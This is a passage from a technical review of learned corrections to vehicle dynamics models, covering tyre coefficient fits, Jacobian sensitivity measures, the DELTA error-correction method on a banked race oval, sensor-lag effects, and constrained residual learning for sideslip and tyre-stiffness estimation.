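The estimates and their standard deviations agree across the tables to all six printed decimals. The tables for bumps, roll and tyre temperature differ only in having one more row. The network probably ran on the same undisturbed data every time, though a copying error is also possible. Either way, the tables give no basis for ranking the five disturbances.

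Leal Filho and Fröhlich also take the very small standard deviations, about 0.000002 for the rear B, as a sign that the network is confident in wrong values. But Deep Dynamics doesn't output a confidence, and the standard deviation of its estimates measures how much they vary from one sample to the next. If the network had received data with bumps in it, its coefficients would probably have varied more.

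The deviations have little effect on the tyre curve. The rear C is 18 per cent too low, B is 16 per cent too high and D is 4 per cent too high, but their product, the cornering stiffness, is 1.178 N/rad, against a true value of 1.187. The Magic Formula curves from the two sets of coefficients differ by less than 1 per cent up to 15 degrees of slip, and by 2 per cent at 30 degrees. So the network had found another set of coefficients for practically the same tyre. This ambiguity makes individual Magic Formula coefficients hard to interpret, and it arises even when no force is missing from the model. If the coefficients had absorbed a substantial side force, the curve would have moved.

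### Units, rotation and stability

Leal Filho and Fröhlich prefer g to a direct comparison of Jacobians for two main reasons, and neither holds up.

They argue that direct comparison depends on the choice of coordinates, while g does not. They are right about direct comparison, but g can change with the units. It stays the same under changes of coordinates that preserve lengths, such as rotating the axes. For example, let A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and u = (0, 1). Then Au = (1, 0), and g = 4(1 − 0) = 4. If we measure the first state variable in a unit ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger and the matrix becomes [[0, 10], [0, 0]]. The vector u stays the same, but g = 4(100 − 0) = 400, even though the system has not changed. On the example car, measuring sideways speed in centimetres per second would raise g from 1,600 to 16 million.

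In the original paper, Sahbani and colleagues calculate g for a weight on a spring under three scalings of the axes. With the first scaling, g varies between 0.25 and 4 during each oscillation. With the second it is always 1, and with the third it varies between 0.44 and 2.25. They treat this dependence on scaling as useful because it lets them vary the shape of the path through state space. The idea that g is independent of coordinates may have come from their upper and lower bounds on g, which do not depend on the direction u.

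The other claim, that g depends only on the symmetric part of the Jacobian, ½(A + Aᵀ), is false. The symmetric part determines whether small differences grow or shrink. It is zero for the pure rotation A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], but for u = (1, 0), Au = (0, −1) and g = 4. A matrix of zeros has the same symmetric part and gives g = 0. The quantity g is largely a measure of rotation, since it leaves out the part of Au that lies along u.

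Because of this omission, a stable car and an unstable one can have the same g. Changing the signs of the two fives in the example car's matrix gives [[5, −20], [0, 5]]. For u = (0, 1), g is still 4(425 − 25) = 1,600, and it is unchanged in every other direction too. But within a second, a sideways disturbance shrinks to less than 1 per cent in the original car and grows almost 150-fold in the altered one. This contradicts Leal Filho and Fröhlich's statement that a small difference in g implies a small difference in the symmetric part.

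The choice of u makes matters worse. Suppose a car drives straight ahead at constant speed and its state includes its position. The state then moves only forward. Since tyre forces don't depend on where the car is, Au and g are both zero, whether the car is stable or would spin after the slightest disturbance. If the state contains only velocities, it doesn't change in steady driving, so u has no direction. More generally, a learned model that is exactly right along a path with fixed controls also has the right g in the direction of the path. It can still be wrong about what happens when the car is disturbed from that path, which is what the sensitivities were meant to check.

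### What a comparison of sensitivities can show

Comparing Jacobians is still useful, as long as the comparison states its units and looks at sideways disturbances. In the earlier example of a car in a left-hand bend, the measured sideways force was 600 N less than the model computed. One correction attributes the deficit to wind and another to tyres that are 13 per cent softer. Both predict the same path through that bend, but softer tyres change the first entry of the Jacobian from −5 to −4.3, whereas the wind leaves it within 1 per cent of −5. After 0.2 seconds, 37 per cent of a sideways disturbance remains if wind caused the deficit, and 42 per cent if softer tyres did.

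Training on one-step errors does little to separate the two corrections. After a disturbance of 0.1 m/s, their predictions would differ by only 0.003 m/s over one of Deep Dynamics' 0.04-second steps, while the model's typical one-step error on the real race car was 0.073 m/s. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) describes a remedy for simulated systems. The remedy starts the true and learned models from the same randomly disturbed state and penalises the distance between their trajectories, which indirectly penalises errors in the Jacobian. The paper notes that the effect per step weakens as the time step gets shorter, as in the car example.

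An engineer can't restart a real car from a slightly different state and would have to create the disturbance, for instance with short steering pulses in a steady bend. The difference between 37 and 42 per cent of 0.1 m/s is only 0.005 m/s, less than the one-step errors that Bou Ghosn and colleagues measured even in gentle driving, so detecting it would take larger pulses or many repetitions. The true equations are also unknown for a real car on a real road, so the reference would have to be the measured response.

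### Experiments with measured wind and measured roads

A direct test of a learned correction would measure the missing force, withhold that measurement from the model, and check whether the correction follows it. The measurement part has already been done, but without a learned correction.

Brandt measured gusts on a moving car at the Hällered proving ground in Sweden. A probe with seven pressure holes, mounted 37 cm above the roof of a 1,856 kg compact SUV, measured the speed and angle of the oncoming air. A satellite receiver and an inertial unit recorded the car's motion. Three experienced drivers drove along the two 1.1 km straights of an oval at 140, 155, 170 and 185 km/h, and were told to hold the steering wheel still. They pressed a button whenever the car felt unstable. Over six weeks they made 407 runs, covering 448 km, and pressed the button 255 times.

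Brandt then compared the three seconds before each press with all the data:

| Change within three seconds | All data | Before a button press |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswind, 5.5 m/s or more | 14% | about 50% |
| Sideways acceleration, more than 0.5 m/s² | 36% | 75% |
| Yaw rate, more than 1 degree per second | 8% | 33% |

Changes in roll, pitch and vertical acceleration hardly differed between the two groups. The link between gusts and sideways motion is clear, but 16 per cent of the presses came when the crosswind had changed by no more than 3.3 m/s. Something other than wind must sometimes have moved the car, or made the driver think it had moved. A correction trained on these recordings would therefore be fitted to motion with a mixture of causes, even on a dry, straight track.

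The instruments are accurate enough for this test. The inertial unit's accuracy of 0.032 m/s² corresponds to about 60 N on this car, and the probe's accuracy of 1 degree corresponds to a crosswind of about 0.7 m/s at 140 km/h. The car drives the oval's two straights in opposite directions, so a steady wind that pushes it left on one straight pushes it right on the other, while a misaligned wheel always pulls to the same side. An engineer could train a correction on such runs without the probe's data and plot it against the measured crosswind. A correction that had learned the effect of wind would change sign between the straights. But a straight-line test involves only small slip angles, so it could not show what the same correction does near the limit of grip.

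The model can also include a separate term for wind. *Lateral Wind Estimation and Backstepping Compensation for Safer Self-Driving Racecars* (Pedone, Trumić and Fagiolini, 2023) treats the wind's side force and turning moment as two unknown inputs to a single-track model. Its estimator needs the car's forward speed, its steering angle, and its position and heading relative to the path. It uses these to calculate the sideways and yaw accelerations, subtracts the part explained by the tyre model, and attributes the rest to wind. In simulations with a detailed model of a driverless race car and random gusts, it outperformed existing methods, including when measurements were noisy.

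The estimate is a physical quantity with a unit, so an engineer could compare it directly with a roof probe's measurement. However, its accuracy depends on the tyre model. If the tyres were 13 per cent softer than assumed, the method would estimate a wind force of 600 N in the left-hand bend on a calm day. The method also assumes a flat road, so it would mistake the effect of banking for wind. Calculating acceleration from position also magnifies sensor noise. With readings 0.01 seconds apart, an error of one millimetre in a single reading produces a false acceleration of 10 m/s².

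*TerrainForge* (2026), a system that edits road shapes in recorded driving scenes, includes a check against real measurements. It recovers the road's height profile from a car's recorded altitude. The 13 recordings contained 96 stretches where the road's shape changed noticeably. On held-out test data, a prediction that assumed a flat road had a typical error of 1.03 degrees in the car's pitch, the angle at which its nose points up or down. With the recovered profile, the error fell to 0.24 degrees for a simple geometric model and 0.26 for a model with suspension, so nearly all of the gain came from knowing the road's shape and none from the more detailed vehicle model. These are gradual rises and dips rather than the sharp bumps in Leal Filho and Fröhlich's study, and pitch has little direct effect on cornering. But the same recordings could be used to test a learned correction, by checking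 whether it changes where the measured road does.

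## Race cars on an unfamiliar banked oval: recovering a known missing force

Another way to test a correction is to delete a calculable force from the nominal model and check whether the correction recovers it. Holle did this in November 2026 with DELTA, the correction that updates from its own recent errors, by deleting gravity on a banked race track.

### From a flat road course to a steep oval

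The recordings, like those used to test Deep Dynamics, come from the Indy Autonomous Challenge. Holle fitted three models on the flat Putnam Park road course and tested them on the Las Vegas oval. *TUM autonomous motorsport*, a 2022 description of one team's racing software, gives the oval's banking as up to 20 degrees. At that angle, gravity pulls an 803 kg car sideways with a force of about 2,700 N, equivalent to an acceleration of 3.4 m/s².

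The physics model is a single-track model with 13 fitted coefficients. It includes the gravity term g sin θ, using the bank angle θ measured at the start of each prediction and holding it constant. The other two models are Deep Dynamics, whose network sets the coefficients within bounds, and a reimplementation of DynSSM, which adds a learned correction to coefficients of this kind. Neither has a gravity term in its velocity equations. Deep Dynamics ran in two versions, one with the original 0.6 seconds of driving history and one that Holle retrained with 2 seconds.

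Two simple references complete the comparison. One holds the car's forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate at their present values, so the car continues on its present arc. The other, the oracle, uses the velocities that the sensors went on to measure and only adds them up into a path. These are the mean position errors at the end of the horizon:

| Predictor | After 0.6 s | After 2 s | After 2 s, with DELTA |
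|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocities | 0.178 m | 0.971 m | 1.008 m |
| Physics model | 0.196 m | 1.469 m | 0.584 m |
| Deep Dynamics, 0.6 s history | 0.311 m | 3.348 m | 1.507 m |
| Deep Dynamics, 2 s history | 0.223 m | 1.691 m | 1.115 m |
| DynSSM, reimplemented | 0.188 m | 1.745 m | 0.602 m |
| Oracle | 0.157 m | 0.504 m | not applicable |

At 2 seconds, without DELTA, all the vehicle models are worse than assuming that nothing changes. The physics model's error is 51 per cent larger, even though it has the correct gravity term. The DynSSM figure averages five training runs, which ranged from 1.43 to 2.10 m, so the order of the models in the middle of the table is uncertain.

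### Why a 0.6-second test hid the problem

At 0.6 seconds, the constant-velocity prediction is only 2 cm worse than the oracle, so a perfect vehicle model could improve on it by about 2 cm. Errors in a poor model also have little time to grow. If nothing opposes it, an acceleration error of 1 m/s² moves the predicted position by 0.18 m after 0.6 seconds and by 2 m after 2 seconds. These cars' controllers plan up to 2.6 seconds ahead, so the longer test is the relevant one.

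Measurement error also matters more over a short horizon. After one 0.04-second step, every predictor is 3 cm off. The first predicted position depends only on the measured starting velocities, so this error comes from a mismatch between the position and velocity measurements.

The physics model's error then exceeds that of the constant-velocity prediction by 2 cm at 0.6 seconds, 13 cm at 1.2 seconds and 50 cm at 2 seconds. The effect of a constant error in sideways acceleration would grow with the square of time, or about 11-fold between 0.6 and 2 seconds. The effect of a constant error in yaw acceleration would grow with the cube, or about 37-fold, because it has to turn the car before moving it sideways. The observed growth of about 25-fold suggests both errors are present.

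The original tests had no such references. *DynSSM* reports an error of 0.246 m after 0.6 seconds in Las Vegas, compared with 0.302 m for Deep Dynamics. Under the same protocol, holding velocities constant gives an error of 0.230 m. The error also depends on which samples are used. The evaluation script for Deep Dynamics covers only the first 3,000 samples, on which the model's error was 0.142 m, compared with 0.324 m on the whole recording.

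Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) also found, in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, that a model assuming pedestrians keep walking at the same velocity could outperform the best neural networks of the time. *Forecasting Motion in the Wild* (2026), a study of animal motion, compares its model with three simple predictors: no motion, constant velocity, and an oracle that knows the true average velocity.

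A vehicle model should be compared with both references. If it cannot beat constant velocities, its equations are adding error. The oracle shows the error that would remain if the model predicted every velocity correctly. In Las Vegas that was 0.504 m at 2 seconds, more than half of the constant-velocity error. Any reduction in this remaining error should not be attributed to a correction for a missing force.

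### How DELTA corrects a prediction

DELTA needs no training before the drive. It works in four steps:

1. **Measure the last error.** After each time step Δt of 0.04 seconds, the software turns the latest prediction error into an acceleration:

   e = (measured velocities − predicted velocities) / Δt

This gives three errors, for forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate. The software discards implausible values, such as a sideways error above 30 m/s². That limit is about three times gravity, so it removes sensor glitches but would keep almost any force error.

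2. **File the error in a table.** The table has 28 cells, from seven bands of speed and four bands of lateral acceleration (speed times yaw rate, ignoring direction). Each cell keeps a running average that gradually forgets old errors. A cell with little data leans on the average of all errors:

   cell value = (n × cell average + κ × overall average) / (n + κ)

Here n is the amount of data in the cell and κ is a fixed number. When n equals κ, the value lies halfway between the two averages. The table takes effect after 500 errors, or about 20 seconds of driving.

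3. **Add a fast term.** The table changes slowly, so the software also averages the last five errors and calculates how far this average is from the table's value for the present situation.

4. **Correct every step of the prediction.** At time t into the horizon, the correction is

   d(t) = cell value at the predicted state + (recent average − cell value now) × exp(−t/τ)

   The software adds Δt × d(t) to the three predicted velocities, and position and heading follow from them.

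Suppose the table holds −0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration for the car's current cell, while the last five errors average −1.5 m/s². The correction starts at −1.5. If the predicted car stays in that cell, the correction reaches about −0.87 after time τ and eventually approaches −0.5. If the predicted car enters a bend, the software uses the cell for that bend, so the correction can account for a change before it appears in the recent errors.

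DELTA is fast enough for controllers that try out thousands of possible inputs. On a graphics card, computing 16,384 predictions, each covering 2 seconds, took 9.3 ms with the physics model alone and 10.3 ms with DELTA.

The idea goes back to offset-free MPC, a process control method that adds an unknown constant disturbance to the model and estimates it from prediction errors. *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a more similar method, which fits a small linear correction to the errors from similar moments on earlier laps. It drove a full-size Indy car at Putnam Park. Where similar moments are lacking, the correction shrinks towards zero, leaving the nominal model nearly unchanged. An earlier version learned the whole model instead of its error, so when data were scarce it had no physics model to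 fall back on. Xue and colleagues' car improved over repeated laps of one track, whereas DELTA had to handle a new track.

### Results on two cars

With DELTA, the physics model's error at 2 seconds fell from 1.469 to 0.584 m. This closes 83 per cent of the gap between the constant-velocity predictor and the oracle. DELTA mostly removed a steady sideways error. After 2 seconds, the uncorrected model's predicted positions were on average 0.75 m too far to one side, compared with 0.09 m for the corrected model. DELTA did not improve the constant-velocity predictor, so the gain depends on having a vehicle model to correct.

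The physics model's narrow lead over DynSSM is less certain. Holle took some starting values for the fit from an earlier model that had used test data from Las Vegas. With neutral starting values, the physics model was 8 per cent behind DynSSM when both used DELTA.

Holle evaluated the Las Vegas recordings many times while developing DELTA, so its settings and design could have drifted towards that data. To guard against this, he wrote down five hypotheses before testing on a second car. The recordings come from Nye, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *BETTY Dataset*, a collection of more than 13 hours of driving by three teams with the same type of car. He refitted the models on Monza, another road course, and tested them on two Las Vegas recordings. The data supported all five hypotheses:

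| Comparison at 2 s | Errors | Difference (99 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics with DELTA against constant velocities | 0.861 and 1.999 m | −57% (−67 to −44) |
| Physics with DELTA against physics alone | 0.861 and 2.245 m | −62% (−69 to −51) |
| DELTA's live table against a table from Monza | 0.861 and 1.667 m | −48% (−56 to −36) |
| DynSSM with DELTA against DynSSM alone | 1.087 and 2.589 m | −58% (−64 to −50) |
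| Physics against DynSSM, both with DELTA, no bank angle | 0.924 and 1.141 m | −19% (−36 to +2) |

For the last row, the hypothesis was only that the physics model would be no more than 5 per cent worse. The results are good evidence that DELTA's benefit does not depend on one car. They provide little evidence about other ovals, because every real-world test on an unfamiliar track took place in Las Vegas, and Holle had chosen DELTA's settings using another Las Vegas recording from the same collection.

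Removing parts of DELTA shows that its correction of yaw rate contributed most to the gain, although on the second car the correction of sideways speed contributed as much. Gravity on a bank pushes the car sideways without turning it, and the physics model already included gravity, so DELTA was also correcting something else. An asymmetric wheel set-up, which teams commonly use on ovals, would turn the car steadily to one side, but so would a small error in the measured steering angle.

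Replacing the 28 cells with a single cell, while keeping the fast term, raised the error by 10 to 40 per cent. Separate cells for left and right turns did not help during development, perhaps because an oval turns in only one direction. Holle also froze the table at the end of a recording and reused it from the start of that recording. The frozen table was 21 per cent worse than the live one, so the error it was correcting had changed during the drive, as it might when tyres warm up.

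### Driving in simulation, and a sudden loss of grip

In a closed-loop simulation, an MPC controller tried 1,024 input sequences in each cycle, each covering the next 2 seconds, and used up to 85 per cent of the available friction. The simulated car had parameters from the second car's data. Without DELTA, the car left the track in five of the six combinations of three models and two banked ovals, for up to 16 per cent of driving time. With DELTA, it never left the track on either oval.

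A fixed table did much worse on the ovals. Holle filled one with data from an hour of simulated driving on three road courses and gave it to the physics model. The table predicted as well as the live one on road courses, but on the ovals the car spent 26 and 28 per cent of the time off the track, compared with 3.5 and 11 per cent with no correction. The fixed table applied corrections sized for flat roads to a banked track.

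DELTA also failed in some runs on Monza. When the controller used all of the available friction, the car stopped after a chicane in three of five runs with the physics model and in four of five with Deep Dynamics. With the physics model, the stops disappeared when Holle faded out the correction below 15 m/s, but he chose that threshold using the same runs.

The most serious failure followed a sudden 30 per cent loss of grip. When the controller used up to 85 per cent of the original friction, the car left the track in every run. DELTA corrects the predicted velocities, but the controller still plans against the old friction limit, so its plans can require more force than the tyres can supply. When the controller used up to 70 per cent, the live table's predictions were 2 to 7 per cent worse than the fixed table's before the loss and 6 to 7 per cent better after it.

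The form of the correction is also part of the problem, because within a cell DELTA adds the same acceleration whatever the steering angle. This moves the predicted path but leaves the Jacobian almost unchanged, so the model still predicts the old response to extra steering, even though a tyre that has lost grip responds less. The table also updates a cell only when a new error falls into it. After the road turns slippery, the cells for fast bends keep their values from the old surface until the car revisits them.

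### Deleting the banking term

Gravity on a banked road suits a deletion test because it is large and can be calculated from the measured bank angle. The Las Vegas profile in the simulation runs from 5.9 to 21.1 degrees, which gives an acceleration of 1.0 to 3.5 m/s². For the first car, Holle fitted the model only on Putnam Park, which is flat, so the gravity term was zero. The fitted tyre coefficients therefore could not have absorbed any effect of banking, and he could delete the term without refitting the model. The test is less clean for the second car, because he fitted the model on Monza and estimated the bank angle from the car's inertial sensor.

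Removing the gravity term raised the physics model's error by 34 to 96 per cent in four evaluations, but by only 7 to 23 per cent with DELTA. On the second car, the corrected model's error rose by 6 cm, from 0.861 to 0.924 m. The uncorrected model's error rose by at least 34 per cent from 2.245 m, or at least 76 cm, so DELTA prevented more than nine tenths of the increase.

Of the tests on real cars described so far, this one comes closest to showing that a correction can represent a missing force. Leal Filho and Fröhlich added forces to the reference equations, not to the data. Here a real force acted on the car, and the correction had to be learned from the car's motion. Because the deletion changes only one thing, it is stronger evidence than a small prediction error alone, which could have many causes.

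Yin, Le Guen and colleagues ran a similar test in simulation in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2020). They removed friction from the equation of a pendulum and trained a neural network to supply what was missing, while keeping the network's contribution as small as the data allowed. The combined model forecast the motion almost as accurately as the true equation. Fitting the frictionless equation alone gave a natural frequency that was off by 13 per cent, because that coefficient had absorbed part of the friction. Adding the network reduced the error to 4 per cent.

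They also put friction back in the equation, and the measured size of the network's contribution fell from 132 to 8.5. A correction that represents a missing force should shrink like this when the force is added to the model. On the car, engineers could run the same check in physical units by comparing DELTA's table with and without the gravity term. The sideways entries should differ by g sin θ, averaged over the samples in each cell, while the entries for forward speed and yaw rate should barely change. Holle reports position errors but not table entries, so his test shows that DELTA compensated for the force, but not that the force appears in the table with the right size.

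The test also favours DELTA in two ways. Gravity on a bank doesn't depend on the car's speed or steering, so a table of constant accelerations is the right form for it. Recovering the loss of cornering grip under braking, if that were deleted from the model instead, would be harder because the effect changes with the driver's inputs. The table also isn't indexed by position or bank angle, and works because the steep banking on an oval is in the turns, where lateral acceleration is high. On a road course with one flat bend and one banked at 10 degrees, both taken at the same speed and lateral acceleration, the two bends would share a cell. The cell's average would be wrong by about 0.85 m/s² in each bend, and only the fast term could correct the error.

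A successful deletion test does not show what else the correction contains. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) gives a condition for determining disturbances from measurements in offset-free MPC, which implies that an engineer cannot estimate more constant disturbances than there are measured outputs. DELTA compares three velocities, so each cell can hold three numbers, too few to separate the effects of banking, side wind, front tyres and rear tyres. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about models that train physics and a neural network together. Even a perfect fit to the data does not guarantee that each part has learned its own share, and a flexible network can overpower the physics. DELTA avoids the second problem because it does not change the fitted model.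 Ye and colleagues propose training on groups of recordings from the same underlying system, which for cars might mean recordings made with one set of tyres on one day.

When Holle added the correct gravity term to DynSSM, the error at 2 seconds fell from 1.745 to 1.259 m without DELTA but rose from 0.602 to 0.756 m with it. He had not found the cause. The explicit term may do worse because it keeps the bank angle from the start of the horizon, whereas the table can switch to a steeper bend as the predicted car enters it. But the physics model also holds its bank angle constant, and the term helped there. DynSSM and DELTA together must contain errors that partly cancel, and adding the true force disrupted that cancellation. An engineer who judged the gravity term by the corrected error alone would have removed it.

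### Sensor errors that look like forces

DELTA also corrects measurement errors, so a faulty sensor can look like a missing force. Suppose the sensor for sideways speed is misaligned by half a degree. On the 1,500 kg example car, with a cornering stiffness of 75,000 N/rad at each axle, the slip angles are then wrong by half a degree, and the model computes about 1,300 N too much or too little sideways force. The table stores this as 0.9 m/s² of missing acceleration. The correction improves the predicted velocities, but it doesn't mean the tyres have lost grip.

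Timing errors are harder to notice. In the main Las Vegas recordings, the position signal lags 33 to 41 ms behind the velocities, roughly one sample. At constant velocity this does no harm to a prediction, because the starting and final positions are late by the same distance in the same direction. *Efficient Attitude Estimators* (2020), a tutorial on navigation sensors, notes that such a lag shows only when the vehicle accelerates. The resulting error in the predicted position is

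position error ≈ lag × change in velocity

In a bend at 5 m/s², the velocity changes by 3 m/s within 0.6 seconds, so a lag of 37 ms causes a position error of 0.11 m. A constant sideways acceleration error of 0.6 m/s², which on this car corresponds to a force of about 500 N, would produce the same position error. The two errors differ over a longer horizon, because at constant acceleration the error from the lag grows in proportion to time and the error from a force grows faster.

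Holle measured how much a correction could gain from this. He learned a position offset from past errors at the end of the horizon and added it to later predictions. At 0.6 seconds, it cut the error of the physics model with DELTA by 28 per cent and that of the oracle by 32 per cent. The oracle contains no forces, so its improvement has nothing to do with vehicle dynamics. On the second car's data, the same method gained less than 2 per cent. DELTA compares only velocities, so it cannot use the lag, but any correction that learns from positions can.

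A model fitted on the test track can also learn such errors without an explicit offset. When Holle fitted the physics model on one Putnam Park recording and tested it on another, its error at 0.6 seconds was 0.068 m, far below the oracle's 0.175 m. The oracle already uses the measured velocities, so better physics cannot explain the gap. The fit minimised position error and must have absorbed the disagreement between the sensors. Beating the oracle is therefore a warning sign that a model has learned sensor errors. Adding DELTA to this model doubled its error. Across eight same-track comparisons, DELTA reduced the error whenever the model alone was worse than the oracle and increased it whenever the model was better.

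Engineers can check for a lag before they fit anything. *Robust Dead Reckoning* (2018) calculates the yaw rate from both satellite positioning and the car's inertial sensor, then shifts one signal in time until the two match best. Over 200 seconds of driving, the satellite signal was 130 ms late. *Galilean State Estimation for Inertial Navigation Systems with Unknown Time Delay* (2026) describes a filter that estimates the delay together with position and velocity.

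An optical sensor can help identify the velocity errors that DELTA does absorb. Some of the recordings of Nye and colleagues include data from such a sensor, which directly measures the car's sideways motion over the ground. An engineer could run DELTA once with the usual velocity estimate and once with the optical measurement. Table entries that change between the two runs come from velocity errors, and entries that stay the same are better candidates for a missing force.

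## Sideslip estimation: when a correction hides a change in the tyres

Ordinary cars don't carry the optical sensors that test vehicles use to measure sideways motion. A stability control system needs the sideslip angle, the angle between where the car points and where it travels, so its software estimates the angle from other sensors. The estimate depends on the tyres' cornering stiffness, which changes with wear, pressure, load and temperature, so many estimators update their stiffness values as the car drives. *Sensitivity-Orthogonal Residual Learning for Adaptive Sideslip and Cornering Stiffness Estimation* (Ji, Won and Han, 2026) examines how adding a learned correction affects this update.

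An outdated tyre stiffness noticeably affects the sideslip estimate. In a bend at 3 m/s², the 1,500 kg example car, with 75,000 N/rad at each axle, needs a rear slip angle of 1.7 degrees. If the tyres are a fifth softer, it needs 2.1 degrees, so an estimator that still uses the old stiffness gets the sideslip wrong by 0.4 degrees. The stiffness estimate is also useful in itself, because a falling value can reveal a problem with the tyres.

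### How the filter works

Ji and colleagues use an extended Kalman filter, a relative of the one that Wegrzynowski and colleagues used to estimate velocity. It estimates the sideslip angle, the yaw rate, a scale factor for the stiffness of each axle, and a slowly changing offset in the yaw-rate sensor. A scale factor of 0.8 means that the axle is a fifth softer than its nominal value. The filter repeats four steps 100 times a second:

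1. **Predict the motion.** The single-track model, with linear tyres and the current stiffness, gives the next sideslip angle and yaw rate. The other three estimates stay as they are.
2. **Predict the readings.** The filter computes what the yaw-rate sensor and the accelerometer should show.
3. **Compare.** It subtracts these predictions from the real readings.
4. **Adjust.** It multiplies the two errors by a matrix of weights, the Kalman gain, and adds the results to the five estimates. An estimate changes most when it is uncertain and has a strong effect on the readings.

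Tyre stiffness doesn't affect the sensor readings on a straight road, so the filter can estimate it only in bends, preferably while the steering angle is changing.

### Two ways to remove the same error

The single-track model leaves out effects such as load transfer and steering flex, so Ji and colleagues add a learned correction g to the predicted readings. Its inputs are the speed, the steering angle, and the last two readings of yaw rate and lateral acceleration. The smallest version has 30 parameters. Larger versions, with up to 830 parameters, add randomly chosen cosine functions of the same inputs. They fit the correction to the errors that a filter with fixed stiffness makes on recorded drives, and do not change it afterwards.

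If d is the error without the correction, the fourth step becomes

change in stiffness = K (d − g)

where K is the part of the Kalman gain that applies to stiffness. Suppose the tyres soften and the measured acceleration is 0.3 m/s² below the prediction. If the correction has already lowered the prediction by 0.25 m/s², only 0.05 is left, and the stiffness changes by a sixth as much as it otherwise would.

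A fixed function can reproduce the effect of a change in the tyres because its inputs reflect that change. A car with softer tyres responds less to the steering, so the last readings are lower than usual for that steering angle, and the correction can learn to lower the next prediction. The predicted readings then match the sensors even though the stiffness estimate has hardly changed. Checking the fit would not reveal the problem, and Ji and colleagues note that researchers rarely compare the estimated stiffness with an independent reference.

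### Keeping the stiffness pattern out of the correction

The remedy is to calculate what errors a stiffness change would cause and to stop the correction from reproducing them. With the parameters of the car that Ji and colleagues simulated, reducing the stiffness of all four tyres by a fifth lowers the lateral acceleration at 80 km/h by about 10 per cent for the same steering. If the model predicts +3 m/s² in a left bend and −3 m/s² in a right bend, the errors (actual minus predicted) are −0.3 and +0.3 m/s².

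Now suppose the recorded errors are −0.5 in the left bend and +0.1 in the right. They can be split as

(−0.5, +0.1) = (−0.3, +0.3) + (−0.2, −0.2)

The pair (−0.3, +0.3) is the pattern that softer tyres produce. The pair (−0.2, −0.2) is a steady push to the right, which no stiffness change would cause. An unconstrained correction can absorb both, but the constrained correction can absorb only the steady push, so the filter can still detect the softer tyres.

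In a real drive the pattern covers thousands of readings, and each one depends on what happened before, because softer tyres change the sideslip and this affects later readings. Ji and colleagues compute the pattern step by step:

S(k+1) = A S(k) + B

G(k) = C S(k) + D

S is the shift in sideslip and yaw rate at step k per unit change in stiffness, and it starts at zero. A carries the earlier shift forward, and B adds the shift caused by the changed tyre force. C and D convert these effects into G, the resulting changes in the two readings. All four matrices are derivatives of the single-track equations. After dividing each signal by its noise level, the researchers stack the values of G for a whole drive in a matrix Ψ, with one column for each axle.

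The stiffness change that best fits a drive's errors by least squares is

(ΨᵀΨ)⁻¹ Ψᵀ d

With the correction, d becomes d − g. The estimate is therefore unchanged if

Ψᵀ g = 0

The correction is therefore orthogonal to each axle's pattern, meaning that multiplying the two together and summing over the drive gives zero. In the two-bend example, the sum is (−0.3)(−0.2) + (0.3)(−0.2) = 0.

The correction is linear in its parameters, so the condition is a set of linear equations. The software finds the parameter values that satisfy them and searches only among those. Each recorded drive reduces the number of free parameters by up to two, one per axle. With 11 drives, the smallest correction has only 8 of its 30 parameters left to fit, while the largest has 808 of 830.

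The method still needs testing because the guarantee covers only the least-squares estimate over each whole training drive. The filter works differently, because it gives more weight to recent errors and the pattern leaves out the filter's own adjustments. The filter also runs on new drives, where the condition may not hold.

### Changing the tyres by a known amount

Ji and colleagues changed the tyres in the detailed vehicle simulator CarMaker and checked whether the stiffness estimate changed to match. They calculated the true effective stiffness of each axle from the simulated motion. They define the response as 1 if the estimate changes by as much as the true stiffness and 0 if it does not change.

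The training drives had tyres at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1 times normal stiffness. The table shows sideslip errors over 12 drives and responses over the nine of them with altered tyres:

| Correction | Sideslip error | Front response | Rear response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245° | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Unconstrained, 30 parameters | 0.273° | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Constrained, 30 parameters | 0.214° | 0.92 | 0.84 |
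| Unconstrained, 130 parameters | 0.247° | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Constrained, 130 parameters | 0.199° | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Unconstrained, 830 parameters | 0.236° | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Constrained, 830 parameters | 0.191° | 1.07 | 0.95 |

As the unconstrained correction grew from 30 to 830 parameters, its average response fell from 0.79 to 0.39. Its sideslip error also fell, but was never more than 3.7 per cent below that of the uncorrected filter. An engineer who looked only at sideslip error would have chosen the largest version despite its lower response. The constrained correction reduced sideslip error by 12.7 to 22.0 per cent. Its response never fell below that of the uncorrected filter, though at several sizes it overshot by about a tenth at the front axle.

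Six of the nine drives used to calculate the responses were also used in training, which weakens the evidence. The other three had tyres at 0.9 times normal stiffness, a value not used in training, and gave a similar result. With 430 parameters, the average response was 0.39 for the unconstrained correction, 0.91 for the constrained one and about 0.68 for the filter alone.

### One axle at a time

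In the tests above, all four tyres changed together, and the unconstrained 30-parameter correction responded as well as the filter alone. It no longer did when Ji and colleagues changed the stiffness of only one axle, by 15 per cent in either direction.

When the front tyres changed, the front response was 1.01 for the filter without a correction and 1.12 for the filter with the constrained correction. Both barely changed their rear estimates. The filter with the unconstrained correction had a front response of 0.14, and its rear estimate moved in the wrong direction, with a response of −0.53. For a 10 per cent loss of front stiffness, it would estimate a loss of about 1 per cent at the front and a gain of 5 per cent at the rear. When the rear tyres changed, the unconstrained filter attributed about three quarters of the change to the front axle, while the other two attributed a tenth or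 less.

A softer front axle and a stiffer rear axle both make a car turn less for a given steering angle, which may be why the wrong answer could still fit the yaw rate. But the rear stiffness determines how much the car slides in a steady bend, so getting it wrong affects the sideslip estimate. The average sideslip error in these drives was 0.293 degrees with no correction, 0.329 with the unconstrained correction and 0.263 with the constrained one.

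### A change during the drive

In another simulated drive, at 80 km/h, all four tyres lost a fifth of their stiffness after two minutes and regained it two minutes later. All three filters used here either had no correction or had one with 30 parameters:

| Correction | Time to reach 90% of the change, front and rear | Sideslip error, first 20 s | Sideslip error, next 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 and 7.6 s | 0.234° | 0.255° |
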